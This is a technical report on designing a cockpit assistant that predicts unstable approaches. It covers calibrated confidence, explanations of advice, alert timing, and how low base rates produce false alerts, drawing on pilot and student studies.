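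Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, in which people rely on a system's output instead of examining the evidence. But some increase in false reports is reasonable. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how people set a cutoff for how much evidence they need and move it according to a system's output. Someone who knows that a target is probably there should accept weaker evidence, and will then miss fewer targets but make more false reports.

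People do not always act on what a display shows about a system's reliability. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), people searched for potholes with a simulated drone and chose at each checkpoint whether to inspect the road themselves or let the drone do it. In bad weather, the drone's accuracy fell from 90 to 50 percent. An on-screen indicator showed the decline throughout, but people who had only this indicator kept relying on the drone. Others also received a brief cue when they relied too much on the drone, such as a warning sign or the message "This choice might not be a good idea". These cues led them to inspect more of the road themselves. Pilots could likewise miss a drop in a confidence value shown in the corner of a cockpit display.

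### Calibrated probabilities

Confidence can help pilots only if it has a reliable meaning. Statisticians call a probability calibrated if, among all the cases to which a system gives confidence *c*, a share *c* turn out to be correct:

P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

If a calibrated assistant predicts a 30 percent risk of instability for each of 100 approaches, about 30 of them should become unstable. This kind of calibration describes the assistant's numbers and is different from calibrated trust, which describes the pilot's attitude.

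A good predictor is calibrated and also gives much higher probabilities to approaches that will become unstable than to those that will not. About 4 percent of approaches are unstable, so an assistant that displayed "4%" on every approach would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the crew judge the one they were flying.

A neural network's raw score is a number between 0 and 1, but it may not be a calibrated probability. Training moves the scores towards 1 for unstable approaches and towards 0 for stable ones. In a flexible network, the scores can keep moving towards these extremes after the network classifies every training flight correctly, and its scores for new flights may then be too extreme.

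A confidence score can also overstate the risk of a rare event. Few ordinary flights include an unstable approach, so engineers often train the network on equal numbers of stable and unstable approaches. In real flying, there are 24 stable approaches for each unstable one. Even if the score is calibrated on the balanced data, a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to real odds of 9 to 24, a probability of 27 percent. A display of "90%" would overstate the risk by more than a factor of three.

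Engineers can correct such errors by comparing scores with outcomes on flights left out of the training data. To confirm that a predicted risk of 10 percent is right to within about three percentage points, they would need roughly 400 approaches with predictions close to 10 percent. They would also need flights on which the crew did not see the predictions, because an accurate predictor looks overconfident when crews respond to it by correcting their approaches.

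The correction also applies only to flights that resemble the ones used to make it. At a new airport, on another aircraft type or in unusual weather, the network still produces a score, which can be close to 0 or 1 even though the network has no relevant data to base it on. An assistant therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar conditions and should show no probability when they occur.

### The effect of misleading confidence

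Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the displayed confidence is wrong. They asked 126 people to identify the cities in photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

| Average confidence shown | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
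|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten percentage points in the displayed confidence, in either direction, removed about 40 percent of the benefit of the advice. Only 29 percent of people who saw confidence that was too low noticed the error, and only 26 percent of those who saw confidence that was too high.

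In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too low, correct or too high, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell to 32 percent, but disuse rose to 80 percent and accuracy did not improve significantly. People had lost trust in the advice as well as in the confidence figure, although the advice was as good as before. Warning pilots during training that an assistant tends to be overconfident may therefore not make their decisions more accurate.

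Pilots might be more careful than people identifying photographs of cities, a task that carries no risk. But pilots would have fewer chances to discover the error, because a crew that goes around when the system predicts an unstable approach never finds out whether the prediction was right.

### When a prediction justifies a go-around

Even with a perfectly calibrated probability, a pilot needs to consider how harmful each error would be. A simple calculation can take both into account. Let *p* be the probability that the approach will be unstable, *G* the harm from an unnecessary go-around, and *L* the harm from continuing an unstable approach. *L* is an average over many approaches that end in a normal landing and a few that end in an accident.

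If the crew go around, they pay *G* when the approach would have been stable, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*G*. If they continue, they pay *L* when it is unstable, so the expected cost is *pL*. Going around is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which simplifies to:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose *L* is nine times *G*. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The next table gives the expected costs in units of *G*.

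| Probability of instability | Cost of continuing | Cost of going around | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Continue |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Equal |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.70 | Go around |
| 45% | 4.05 | 0.55 | Go around |

The ratio of nine is only an illustration, and the threshold is sensitive to it. If *L* and *G* were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent, and if *L* were 99 times *G*, it would be 1 percent. The calculation also leaves out less disruptive responses. Well before the stabilisation gate, a crew can check the speed or extend the flaps earlier, which has almost no downside and is worth doing at a much lower probability. They can also wait for a better prediction. The threshold applies when they have to choose between continuing and going around. At the gate, a crew whose approach is already unstable should go around under the existing rules, whatever the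 assistant predicts.

With a threshold of 10 percent, going around is clearly right at a predicted risk of 30 percent, even though seven out of ten such go-arounds will have been unnecessary. A pilot who saw "Unstable approach, confidence 30%" might well reject the alert, as the icing pilots rejected low-confidence advice. The alert would be harder to dismiss if the display showed "30% risk of unstable approach". For rare and serious events, a display should show the probability of the event rather than confidence in the alert.

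### Numbers or colour bands

There is little evidence that the format of a confidence display makes much difference. Price compared numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, words and faces in a task where people chose prescription drug insurance plans. None of these formats changed trust or performance, even compared with showing no confidence information. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. Seeing an aid's certainty did not help them, whether it was shown as a rating, odds or a percentage. Neither task resembles flying an approach.

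A stronger reason to use colour bands is that pilots don't have to compare a number such as "14%" with the go-around threshold during a busy approach. An airline can work out the threshold in advance and place the edge of a band there. Hiding the exact value then matters little, because every value within a band leads to the same decision.

Badly placed band edges would do harm. If a light stayed green up to a risk of 50 percent, it would be green at 45 percent, where the expected loss from continuing in the example is more than seven times that from going around. A 50 percent threshold is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

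Crews would also need to learn what the bands mean. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that people may misinterpret the boundaries between categories, so they taught their students the percentages behind the two labels. Colour is also ambiguous, because green could mean that the approach looks good or that the assistant is confident in its prediction that the approach will be unstable.

One advantage of a number over fixed bands is that pilots can compare it with a threshold that changes with conditions. Continuing an unstable approach is more dangerous on a short, wet runway. If *L* rose from nine to 19 times *G*, the threshold would fall from 10 to 5 percent. A risk of 7 percent would then justify a go-around, but a light set for ordinary conditions would stay green. The assistant could adjust the bands for the runway and weather, but yellow would then mean different probabilities at different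 airports.

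## Does explaining the advice, or naming the algorithm, improve reliance?

Airline pilots trusted a NASA emergency-landing planner more when it gave reasons for its evaluations. In one of NASA's experiments, pilots who saw more than a bare recommendation also checked the planner's work less often. That experiment contained no wrong advice, so it could not show whether they would have missed errors. In experiments with students that did include wrong advice, explanations led the students to accept more right advice but not to reject more wrong advice. An algorithm's name is even less help in flight, because it is normally the same on every alert.

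### Four kinds of explanation

A confidence value shows how likely an alert is to be right, but not why the assistant raised it. To explain an alert, designers can show the factors behind it, how the assistant generally turns flight data into predictions, the predicted outcome, or the name of the algorithm. People call all of these explanations, but pilots would use them in different ways.

Many designers work with the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on a theory by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, work out what they mean together and then project what will happen next. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, summarise the model's three levels of information:

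- Level 1 is what the system is doing or trying to do.
- Level 2 is why it is doing it.
- Level 3 is what the operator should expect to happen next.

| Kind of explanation | Example for an unstable-approach assistant | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Factors behind this output | "Airspeed high, tailwind" | 2 |
| General logic | Excess speed raises the predicted risk more than late flaps do | 2, but only in general terms |
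| Expected outcome | "30% risk of unstable approach" | 3 |
| Name or type of algorithm | "Neural network" | None |

The factors behind an alert vary from one alert to the next, but the system's general logic stays the same, so a pilot can learn it on the ground. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) groups the reasons for a recommendation with an understanding of how the technology works in a single "analytic" category. A designer could satisfy that category with a description of the software that is no use to a pilot during an approach.

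Under the model, a display doesn't have to include all three levels. According to Sadler and colleagues, an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, and reading the reasons may delay the decision too much, as it might for a crew on an unstable approach.

### NASA's Emergency Landing Planner

The Emergency Landing Planner is NASA software that recommends a runway and a route to it when a crew has to divert. It uses data such as weather, terrain, crosswind and runway length to estimate the risks of the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing. In an early simulator study of the planner, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind. Those who chose a worse option to get a longer runway tended to crash. NASA's researchers thought these pilots might have chosen differently if they had seen the risk.

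Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, tested this idea with 12 airline captains and first officers. The pilots did not fly a simulator but clicked through slides at their own pace. Each worked through six diversions near Denver, two with each of three displays:

- The basic display gave the weather, runway, route and airport facilities for each option, without the planner's evaluation.
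- The "value" display added the planner's estimate of the probability of landing at the first attempt.
- The "logic" display also gave short reasons for its ratings of the route, approach and runway, for example that the crosswind was too high for a safe landing.

Despite its name, the logic display showed the factors behind each evaluation, not the planner's general logic. The researchers taught the pilots that a 34 percent chance of success referred only to the first attempt, so it did not mean a 66 percent chance of a crash.

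Trust was significantly higher with the logic display than with the basic one. The pilots' safety ratings also agreed more closely with the planner's. All 12 preferred the logic display, and one pilot said "it helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed."

In half of the scenarios, however, the pilots knew something important that the planner did not take into account. In one, a passenger needed medical care, but the planner evaluated only the safety of the flight and landing. Pilots with calibrated trust should have ranked the airports differently from the planner in these scenarios. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, and how closely they matched a combined ranking from all the pilots. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation.

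| Display | Match with planner when it had all the facts | Match with planner when it lacked a fact | Match with combined pilot ranking when the planner lacked a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Value | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Logic | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

When the planner had all the facts, pilots agreed with it more after seeing its evaluations. When it lacked a fact, showing the probability alone did not increase agreement, but showing the reasons seems to have done so. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing and caused overtrust, but they also note that the scenarios differed and that pilots may have disagreed about how much the extra information mattered. The effect of the display on these rankings was not statistically significant, and each figure is based on only about a dozen rankings, so overtrust is only a possibility.

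It could plausibly happen when all the reasons on the logic display are true but the advice is still wrong for a crew with a sick passenger. A list of factors helps a pilot check what the system considered, but to find an omission the pilot has to think of something that is not on the list.

### Higher trust and less checking

NASA later built the same algorithm into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a tool for ground operators who would support airliners with smaller crews. Sadler and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as this operator in a realistic simulation. In each of six scenarios, the pilots had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure. The planner recommended a runway for each aircraft. It showed the recommendation alone, with the probability of landing on the first attempt, or with that probability and the reasons.

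For half of the aircraft, the best available option had an 80 to 100 percent chance of landing on the first attempt, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the other half. The pilots could look up the airport weather and approach charts behind a recommendation and explore other airports.

Lyons and colleagues report on trust in the same experiment (though they count 13 pilots), so the two papers are not independent evidence. Trust was highest when the pilots saw reasons and lowest when they saw only the recommendation. Pilots trusted the plain recommendation less if they had already used a fuller display, so part of the difference may be a reaction to losing information.

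The pilots' behaviour changed as well. In the table, the last column combines the two fuller displays, which gave almost the same results.

| What the pilots did | Recommendation only | With probability, or probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk aircraft** | | |
| Checked the weather or charts | about 62% | 28–34% |
| Explored other airports | 74% | 37–38% |
| **High-risk aircraft** | | |
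| Checked the weather or charts | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored other airports | 73% | 76–78% |

Once the pilots had the probability, the reasons made little or no difference to how much they checked. The expected outcome (level 3) seems to have changed their behaviour more than the reasons (level 2) did.

The paper's abstract also reports that pilots agreed more with the planner's recommendations at higher levels of transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pilots accepted between 73 and 95 percent of recommendations, depending on the display and the risk, which left little room for an increase.

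Some of the reduction in checking was sensible. Pilots who spent less time on an aircraft with a safe option had more time for the others, and they still looked for alternatives when the recommended option was risky. Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots trusted the planner's estimate of the risk more than its ability to find the best airport. The pilots may also have seen more to gain from a search when the first option was poor.

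But every recommendation was the best option according to the planner's calculations. The experiment didn't test cases where the planner used an outdated weather report or left out a hazard. The probability would then be wrong, and pilots would need to check the underlying data to find out.

In an invented example, 5 of every 100 recommendations rest on outdated weather, and a pilot who checks the weather always notices. Pilots who check 65 percent of recommendations will miss 1.75 of these errors on average. Those who check 30 percent will miss 3.5 but make 35 fewer checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else they do with the time and how much harm an error does. This cannot be determined from the trust scores, which would be the same whether the unchecked recommendations were right or wrong.

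The questionnaires measured how much the pilots trusted the planner, not how well that trust matched its reliability. Ho and colleagues asked, for example, whether pilots would rely on the planner's top recommendation "without hesitation". If some recommendations are wrong, the highest score on that question indicates too much trust. Lyons and colleagues conclude that automated aids should give the main reasons for their recommendations because this will foster trust. Their results support the claim that reasons foster trust, but a designer would also need to know whether pilots still reject bad recommendations.

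### Explanations when the advice is wrong

The best evidence on wrong advice comes from experiments in which students again chose between two uncrewed vehicles with help from an automated recommender. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of two new experiments with four earlier ones. On average, students who saw more of the recommender's reasoning accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the recommender more. However, they did not reject wrong advice more often, and they were more inclined to agree with the recommender in general.

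In the two new experiments, the recommender was wrong on one mission in five because it had missed a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. Students could detect either error by comparing the fuller display with the map. However, finding an error was not always a reason to reject the advice, because some missions included errors too small to change the recommendation.

Other researchers have found similar problems, even with experts. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work and notes that explanations are prone to cause blind trust, apparently because people do not think hard about them. One remedy is to withhold the recommendation until the person has made an initial decision. This reduces overreliance, but people dislike it and get no help while forming their own view.

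Zhang and colleagues argue that a recommendation encourages people to reason backwards from the answer to the data. They therefore returned to the hints from the diversion interviews, which mark possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight without recommending an airport. They tested four systems with 32 professional pilots: one with this continuous support, one with recommendations, one with both, and one without AI. Continuous support let the pilots think more about matters outside the system's limits, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations.

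An unstable-approach assistant could apply the same idea by highlighting a speed or descent rate as it neared its limit, before any alert. The pilot would then already have the relevant facts in mind when the assistant made a prediction. But the benefit might not carry over, because an approach lasts only a few minutes, while the pilots in the diversion study could use the hints during normal flight.

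People may also need practice with explanations. In the second of the two new student experiments, the fuller display made no difference during the first 50 missions, but in the last 50, students who had it were better at telling right advice from wrong than those with the simpler display. But the pooled results suggest that such gains come from accepting right advice rather than rejecting wrong advice, so pilots' training would need to include cases in which the explanation reveals an error.

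### Letting people choose how much to see

A display could hide the reasons until the pilot asks for them. This would reduce clutter, and people who ask for information might read it more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. For part of each session, the students could choose between the simpler and the fuller display on every mission.

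| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

On average, the students chose the fuller display on only 41 percent of missions, although it appeared without delay and added no significant clutter. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they expected to be hard. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. That could be a problem in a cockpit, where the most harmful errors may not occur in the cases that look difficult.

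Letting the students choose their display did not make them more accurate than either fixed display did. They reported more workload when they had to choose in the first experiment, but not in the second. The fuller display did not significantly improve accuracy overall in either experiment, even when everyone had to use it, so there was little benefit that choice could increase. The students were still improving at the task when the experiments ended, and experienced operators might choose better.

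The results are a reason for an unstable-approach assistant to show the most useful factor without requiring a button press. A message such as "Airspeed Low" is quick to read, and the pilot who most needs it may be too busy to ask for it.

### Algorithms that are easier to explain

The choice of algorithm affects which explanations are possible. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compared three models that predict which of three alternate airports pilots would choose. Forty-six survey participants had ranked the airports in 12 scenarios. The researchers used a formula to extend these preferences to 7,140 artificial scenarios, each with 21 inputs such as crosswind and remaining fuel.

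One of the models was a neural network. The other two used sets of rules that evolved during training. In the simpler version, a rule applied when every input lay between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*:

*l*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ for every input *i*

A pilot could read such a rule as a list of conditions, for example a crosswind below one value and remaining fuel above another. In the more flexible version, a rule applied when the inputs lay within a multidimensional ellipsoid:

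(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *A*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*) ≤ 1

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *μ* is the centre of the ellipsoid and the matrix *A* sets its size, shape and tilt. With 21 inputs, *A* can contain up to 231 different numbers, so a pilot could not check the rule by reading it.

| Model | Accuracy | Can a person read its rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with upper and lower limits | 78.3% | Yes |
| Neural network | 82.2% | No |
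| Rules with ellipsoids | 86.3% | With difficulty |

Quintero Guzman and colleagues favour the ellipsoid model as the best balance between accuracy and transparency, although they acknowledge its rules are hard to interpret. The most readable model made about eight more errors per 100 scenarios. It could still lead to better decisions if pilots used its rules to catch more than eight errors per 100 scenarios that they would otherwise have missed. No pilots used the explanations in this study, so it provides no evidence that they would catch these errors.

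Accuracy here also means agreement with preferences extrapolated from 12 scenarios, not whether the system chose the safest airport. The two can differ, as pilots' preference for long runways in NASA's early study shows.

The study also calculated which inputs most influenced each model, and expected landing performance was among the most important. These results describe a model's general logic and could be useful in training, but they do not explain why the model chose one airport over another in a particular case.

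### What a pilot could do with the name of an algorithm

To help a pilot judge an alert, information has to differ between right and wrong alerts. The name of an algorithm does not. If "neural network" appears next to every alert, then

P(alert is right | "neural network") = P(alert is right)

and the pilot knows only the assistant's overall reliability, as before. The name also gives the pilot nothing to compare with the instruments. SafeTeam's respondents therefore had a good reason, beyond clutter, to leave it off the display.

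Naming the algorithm could even do harm by changing a pilot's trust in every alert. Lyons and colleagues list naming schemes among the things that influence what people expect of a machine. A pilot impressed by "neural network" might follow more alerts, both right and wrong, while one who distrusts AI might follow fewer. Even an accurate description can mislead, since both rule-based models for choosing an airport use "rules" but a pilot could easily read only one model's rules.

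Instructors can teach pilots which errors each type of algorithm is likely to make. For example, a neural network may be unreliable at airports missing from its training data, and a fixed rule may raise needless alerts where its limits do not suit the approach. Pilots can use this knowledge in flight if they learn it as a practical warning, such as "predictions are less reliable on steep approaches", rather than as a fact about software. They also need to know which information the assistant never uses, because a list of reasons for its advice will not show what was left out.

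Ho and colleagues point out that training has limits. Pilots are taught a great deal about flight management computers but still ask what the system is doing and why. The display should therefore show anything they must know during an alert, in a form they can act on.

In post-flight records, the exact version of the algorithm matters more than its type. Suppose an airline updates its assistant halfway through the year and the share of false alerts rises from 10 to 20 percent. If each half of the year had the same number of alerts, the yearly figure would be 15 percent, which alone wouldn't show the change. If the records included the version, the airline could compare the two periods, and investigators could tell which software produced a disputed alert.

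Naming the algorithm becomes useful in flight when the algorithm changes. For example, an assistant might lose the data its predictor needs and fall back on simple limits for speed and descent rate. It could still detect an approach that was already unstable, but could no longer warn of one in advance. The crew would need to know this for the same reason they need to know whether the assistant is running.

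Control automation offers a model for such a message. *Inverting the Human/Automation Equation to Support Situation Awareness* (Kirlik, Ackerman and colleagues, 2015) describes a display for a system that modifies a pilot's control inputs to prevent a loss of control. In earlier trials, pilots did not realise what the system was doing and felt it was hindering them. The new display reads "FEP Armed" (for "flight envelope protection") while the pilot has full control and "FEP Active" when the system is modifying the inputs. It also shows when the protection is off. Each label refers to a difference that matters to the pilot, but the paper describes only the design and a planned experiment, so it does not show that the labels work.

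An assistant that has lost its predictor could likewise display "Prediction unavailable". A label such as "rule-based mode" would describe the same change, but the crew would have to remember how that mode affects the next alert.

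## How early should the assistant speak, and how often may it be wrong?

The earlier an assistant predicts an unstable approach, the more time the crew have to correct it, but the less accurate the prediction is. SafeTeam's workshop participants thought 30 to 60 seconds' notice would be enough, and models can predict that far ahead. But only about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, so a model with good test results may still give more false alerts than correct ones. Designers can limit the harm from false alerts by reserving prominent alerts for the most certain predictions and using quieter ones for the rest.

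### The time a crew needs

At the 15 May workshop, participants considered 30 seconds long enough. They noted that engines need about seven seconds to go from idle to go-around power. They also mentioned the trend arrow on the Airbus speed scale, which shows the speed the aircraft will reach in ten seconds if it keeps accelerating or slowing at its current rate. Participants in the project's internal workshop later that month asked for 30 to 60 seconds' notice.

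The seven seconds matter to a crew who have already decided to go around. Saving the approach usually takes longer, because the crew first have to change the aircraft's speed or path. If an aircraft is 15 knots too fast and slows by half a knot per second, the correction takes 30 seconds, plus the time the crew need to notice the alert and decide what to do. A 30-second warning could therefore be ample for a go-around but too short for a correction.

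An airliner on final approach descends at roughly 700 feet per minute. To give the crew 30 seconds' notice before the stabilisation gate at 1,000 feet, the assistant would have to alert them at about 1,350 feet, when they may be in the middle of setting the final flaps. To give 60 seconds' notice, it would have to alert them at about 1,700 feet, when they could still set the flaps earlier than planned.

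George Mason University (2022) describes a system called Nowcast that would give pilots much more notice by telling them at 3,000 feet whether there will be a problem at 1,000 feet. On a standard three-degree descent path, these heights are about six nautical miles apart, so the crew would have more than two minutes. The university points out that pilots who are unsure whether an approach is stable often assume that it is and continue. An early prediction could resolve that doubt while a correction is still easy, but only if it is reliable enough for pilots to believe it.

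### Accuracy at different distances

Much of what makes an approach stable or unstable happens in the last ten miles before the runway. The crew lowers the landing gear and sets the final flaps, the wind may change, and an air traffic controller may ask the crew to keep their speed up. At ten miles, a predictor has to estimate all of this from the aircraft's current state and from similar past flights.

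Two measures describe how well it does so:

precision = correct alerts / all alerts

recall = correct alerts / all unstable approaches

A false alert lowers precision, and a missed unstable approach lowers recall. Designers can raise recall by lowering the score at which the assistant gives an alert, but it will then usually give more false alerts.

Wang, Sherry and Shortle at George Mason University built one of the first predictors of unstable approaches. According to the SafeTeam Consortium, they used 28 days of flight tracks from one runway at Newark, covering about 8,000 approaches. Their model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The ten inputs included ground speed, rate of descent and distance from the runway's extended centreline. The model made separate predictions of whether the aircraft would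 break the stability limits below 1,000 feet and below 500 feet.

| Distance from the runway | Precision, below 1,000 feet | Recall, below 1,000 feet | Precision, below 500 feet | Recall, below 500 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles | 62.7% | 45.8% | 40.0% | 3.6% |
| 6 nautical miles | 76.0% | 63.9% | 52.6% | 16.5% |
| 3 nautical miles | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.0% | 31.4% |

The best results came three miles out, where an aircraft is already at about 1,000 feet, so an alert there would give the crew no time to become stable by the gate. At ten miles, precision was 62.7 percent, only moderately better than the 47.6 percent that alerting on every approach would have achieved, since that share of approaches counted as unstable.

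The results for 500 feet were much worse. The model had to predict further ahead, and fewer approaches were unstable in that last stretch (17.7 percent). A later version with 22 inputs, including the weather, performed only slightly better. Wang and colleagues left open whether such predictions would be useful on the flight deck.

Walter, at the Technical University of Munich, found the same decline with distance in 2020, using more detailed data from flight recorders. The SafeTeam Consortium reports that Walter compared 12 models, each predicting 20 seconds before the gate whether the approach would be stable. The best had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.608. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.04, the share of approaches that were unstable. The area shrank as Walter moved the prediction from 5 to 40 seconds before the gate.

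### The two SafeClouds.eu models

The models that SafeTeam started from use richer data than Wang's. SafeClouds.eu built them from 64,461 approaches at 89 European airports, as Martínez, Fernández and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Unstable Approaches with Boosting Frameworks and LSTM Networks*.

The model that makes a single prediction at four miles combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. It uses measurements taken every half mile between nine and four miles out. The continuous model is a neural network that processes the last 15 seconds of flight data and updates its prediction every second.

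| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction at 4 nautical miles | 85% | 53% |
| Continuous prediction | 77% | 98% |

These figures come from the SafeTeam Consortium. Martínez and colleagues write instead that the first model detected 85 percent of unstable approaches, which would be its recall. The difference matters to a crew because the model would miss about one unstable approach in seven by Martínez and colleagues' account, but nearly half by the consortium's figures.

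The consortium's version is more likely to be right because it fits another of the consortium's figures better. The consortium reports that 97 percent of the approaches the model classed as stable were in fact stable. If 5 percent of all approaches were unstable, this figure would be just under 98 percent with the model missing 47 percent of the unstable ones, and above 99 percent with it missing only 15 percent.

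Martínez and colleagues also warn that a single prediction at a fixed point comes too late if an approach becomes unstable earlier than usual. A continuous predictor avoids this problem, and participants at SafeTeam's 26 May workshop preferred it.

Like other models of this kind, both are reliable only for flights similar to those in their training data, which covered a limited set of routes, aircraft types and weather.

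### Why rare events produce false alerts

A model's precision depends on how common unstable approaches are in the data used to test it. Statisticians call this share the base rate. If the base rate is *b*, the recall is *r* and the model gives alerts on a share *f* of stable approaches, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In Wang's data, 476 of every 1,000 approaches at Newark counted as unstable and 524 as stable. The model's recall at three miles was 76.2 percent, so it gave correct alerts on about 363 of the unstable approaches. Its precision was 86.7 percent, so it must have given about 418 alerts, including about 56 false ones, or 10.6 percent of the stable approaches.

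If only 4 percent of approaches were unstable and the model's recall and false-alert rate stayed the same, 1,000 approaches would include 40 unstable and 960 stable ones. The model would give about 30 correct alerts and 102 false ones, so its precision would fall from 87 to 23 percent.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other distances and for the first SafeClouds.eu model. The calculation for that model assumes that 5 percent of the approaches in the test data were unstable.

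| Model | Precision in its own data | Correct alerts per 1,000 approaches | False alerts | Missed unstable approaches | Precision if 4% are unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 10 miles | 63% | 18 | 238 | 22 | 7% |
| Wang, 6 miles | 76% | 26 | 176 | 14 | 13% |
| Wang, 3 miles | 87% | 30 | 102 | 10 | 23% |
| SafeClouds.eu, 4 miles | 85% | 21 | 5 | 19 | about 80% |

Wang's model at three miles and the SafeClouds.eu model had almost the same precision, each on its own data. But at a realistic base rate, Wang's model would give about 20 times as many false alerts as the SafeClouds.eu model.

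The calculation assumes that both rates carry over to airlines with a different definition of instability, which may not be true. Newark's high base rate probably reflects strict limits that counted many mild deviations as unstable. With looser limits, the remaining unstable approaches would be more extreme and perhaps easier to detect. But the mild deviations would count as stable, and a model that still flagged them would produce more false alerts. Engineers would have to retrain and retest the model to find out which effect was larger.

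A newer model has the same problem. Jain, Misra and Truong (2022) trained a neural network on light-aircraft approaches, more than half of which they labelled unstable. The SafeTeam Consortium reports that the network had a precision of 79 percent and a recall of 91 percent, and that it misclassified about 24 percent of stable approaches as unstable. If 4 percent of approaches were unstable, its precision would be only about 14 percent.

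The 77 percent precision of SafeClouds.eu's continuous model also needs correcting. Each test case was a one-second sample of a flight, and the published figures imply that about 17 percent of the samples were labeled unstable. The model wrongly predicted instability for about 6 percent of the stable samples. If only 4 percent of samples were unstable, it would give 39 correct predictions of instability and 58 false ones per 1,000 samples, a precision of about 40 percent.

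Even that could understate how often crews would get a false alert. An aircraft takes about three minutes to fly from eight miles out to one mile, so the model makes about 180 predictions, and a single false one could trigger an alert. If the errors were spread across many flights, far more than 6 percent of stable approaches would have at least one. Designers could have the assistant wait until the prediction had persisted for, for example, five seconds. This would prevent alerts from brief errors but give the crew five seconds less warning.

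The formula also limits the false-alert rate. If recall is 76 percent and the base rate is 4 percent, the model can give alerts on at most 3.2 percent of stable approaches for half of all alerts to be correct. For four out of five alerts to be correct, the limit is 0.8 percent.

### How pilots respond to false alerts

With a precision of 23 percent, the assistant would alert a crew on about one approach in eight, and more than three out of four alerts would be false. SafeTeam's participants said on 27 April that crews would come to distrust and abandon an assistant like this, and on 12 May that pilots would ignore it or find it distracting.

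These were predictions about a system nobody had used, but pilots have behaved this way with other systems. In the icing experiment, the aid's low-confidence advice was right 25 percent of the time, and many pilots said they always rejected it. An alert with a precision of 23 percent would be about as reliable. The icing pilots could tell low-confidence advice from high-confidence advice, but if every alert looks the same, a pilot who learns to ignore the false ones will ignore the correct ones too.

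The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter aircraft and pulls it away from the ground when a crash is imminent. Test pilots' trust in the system also depended on its avoiding nuisance activations. An unwanted activation is more disruptive than an unwanted message because it takes the controls from the pilot. Pilots may therefore tolerate more errors from an assistant, but we can't tell how many from experience with the fighter system.

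A nuisance alert is accurate but of no use to the crew, unlike a false alert, which reports a condition that does not exist. For example, participants at the 26 May workshop said that pilots disregard some speed deviations below 1,000 feet at airports with unusual winds, such as Funchal in Madeira. An assistant with standard limits could correctly report every such deviation and still irritate the crew. A better predictor would not help, because the limits are the problem. The SafeTeam Consortium warns that overly strict limits would cause both nuisance alerts and unnecessary go-arounds.

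### Few misses or few false alerts

The consortium concludes that airlines want to minimise missed unstable approaches, whereas pilots want to minimise false alerts. This would be understandable, since pilots put up with the interruptions on every flight, while an airline's safety department reviews recordings from the whole fleet and sees every unstable approach that the assistant missed.

But the evidence for the airline's side is weak. It comes from one workshop with Pegasus and other project partners, where the notes include the entry "Minimize false negatives". The researchers marked this entry as counterintuitive and in need of clarification. The participants may have meant false positives, because people working on these models sometimes confuse the two terms. Martínez and colleagues, for example, write that minimising false negatives means not predicting instability for flights that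 could have landed normally, but such predictions are false positives. Participants at the same workshop also named fewer go-arounds as the assistant's greatest benefit, and false alerts could cause more go-arounds.

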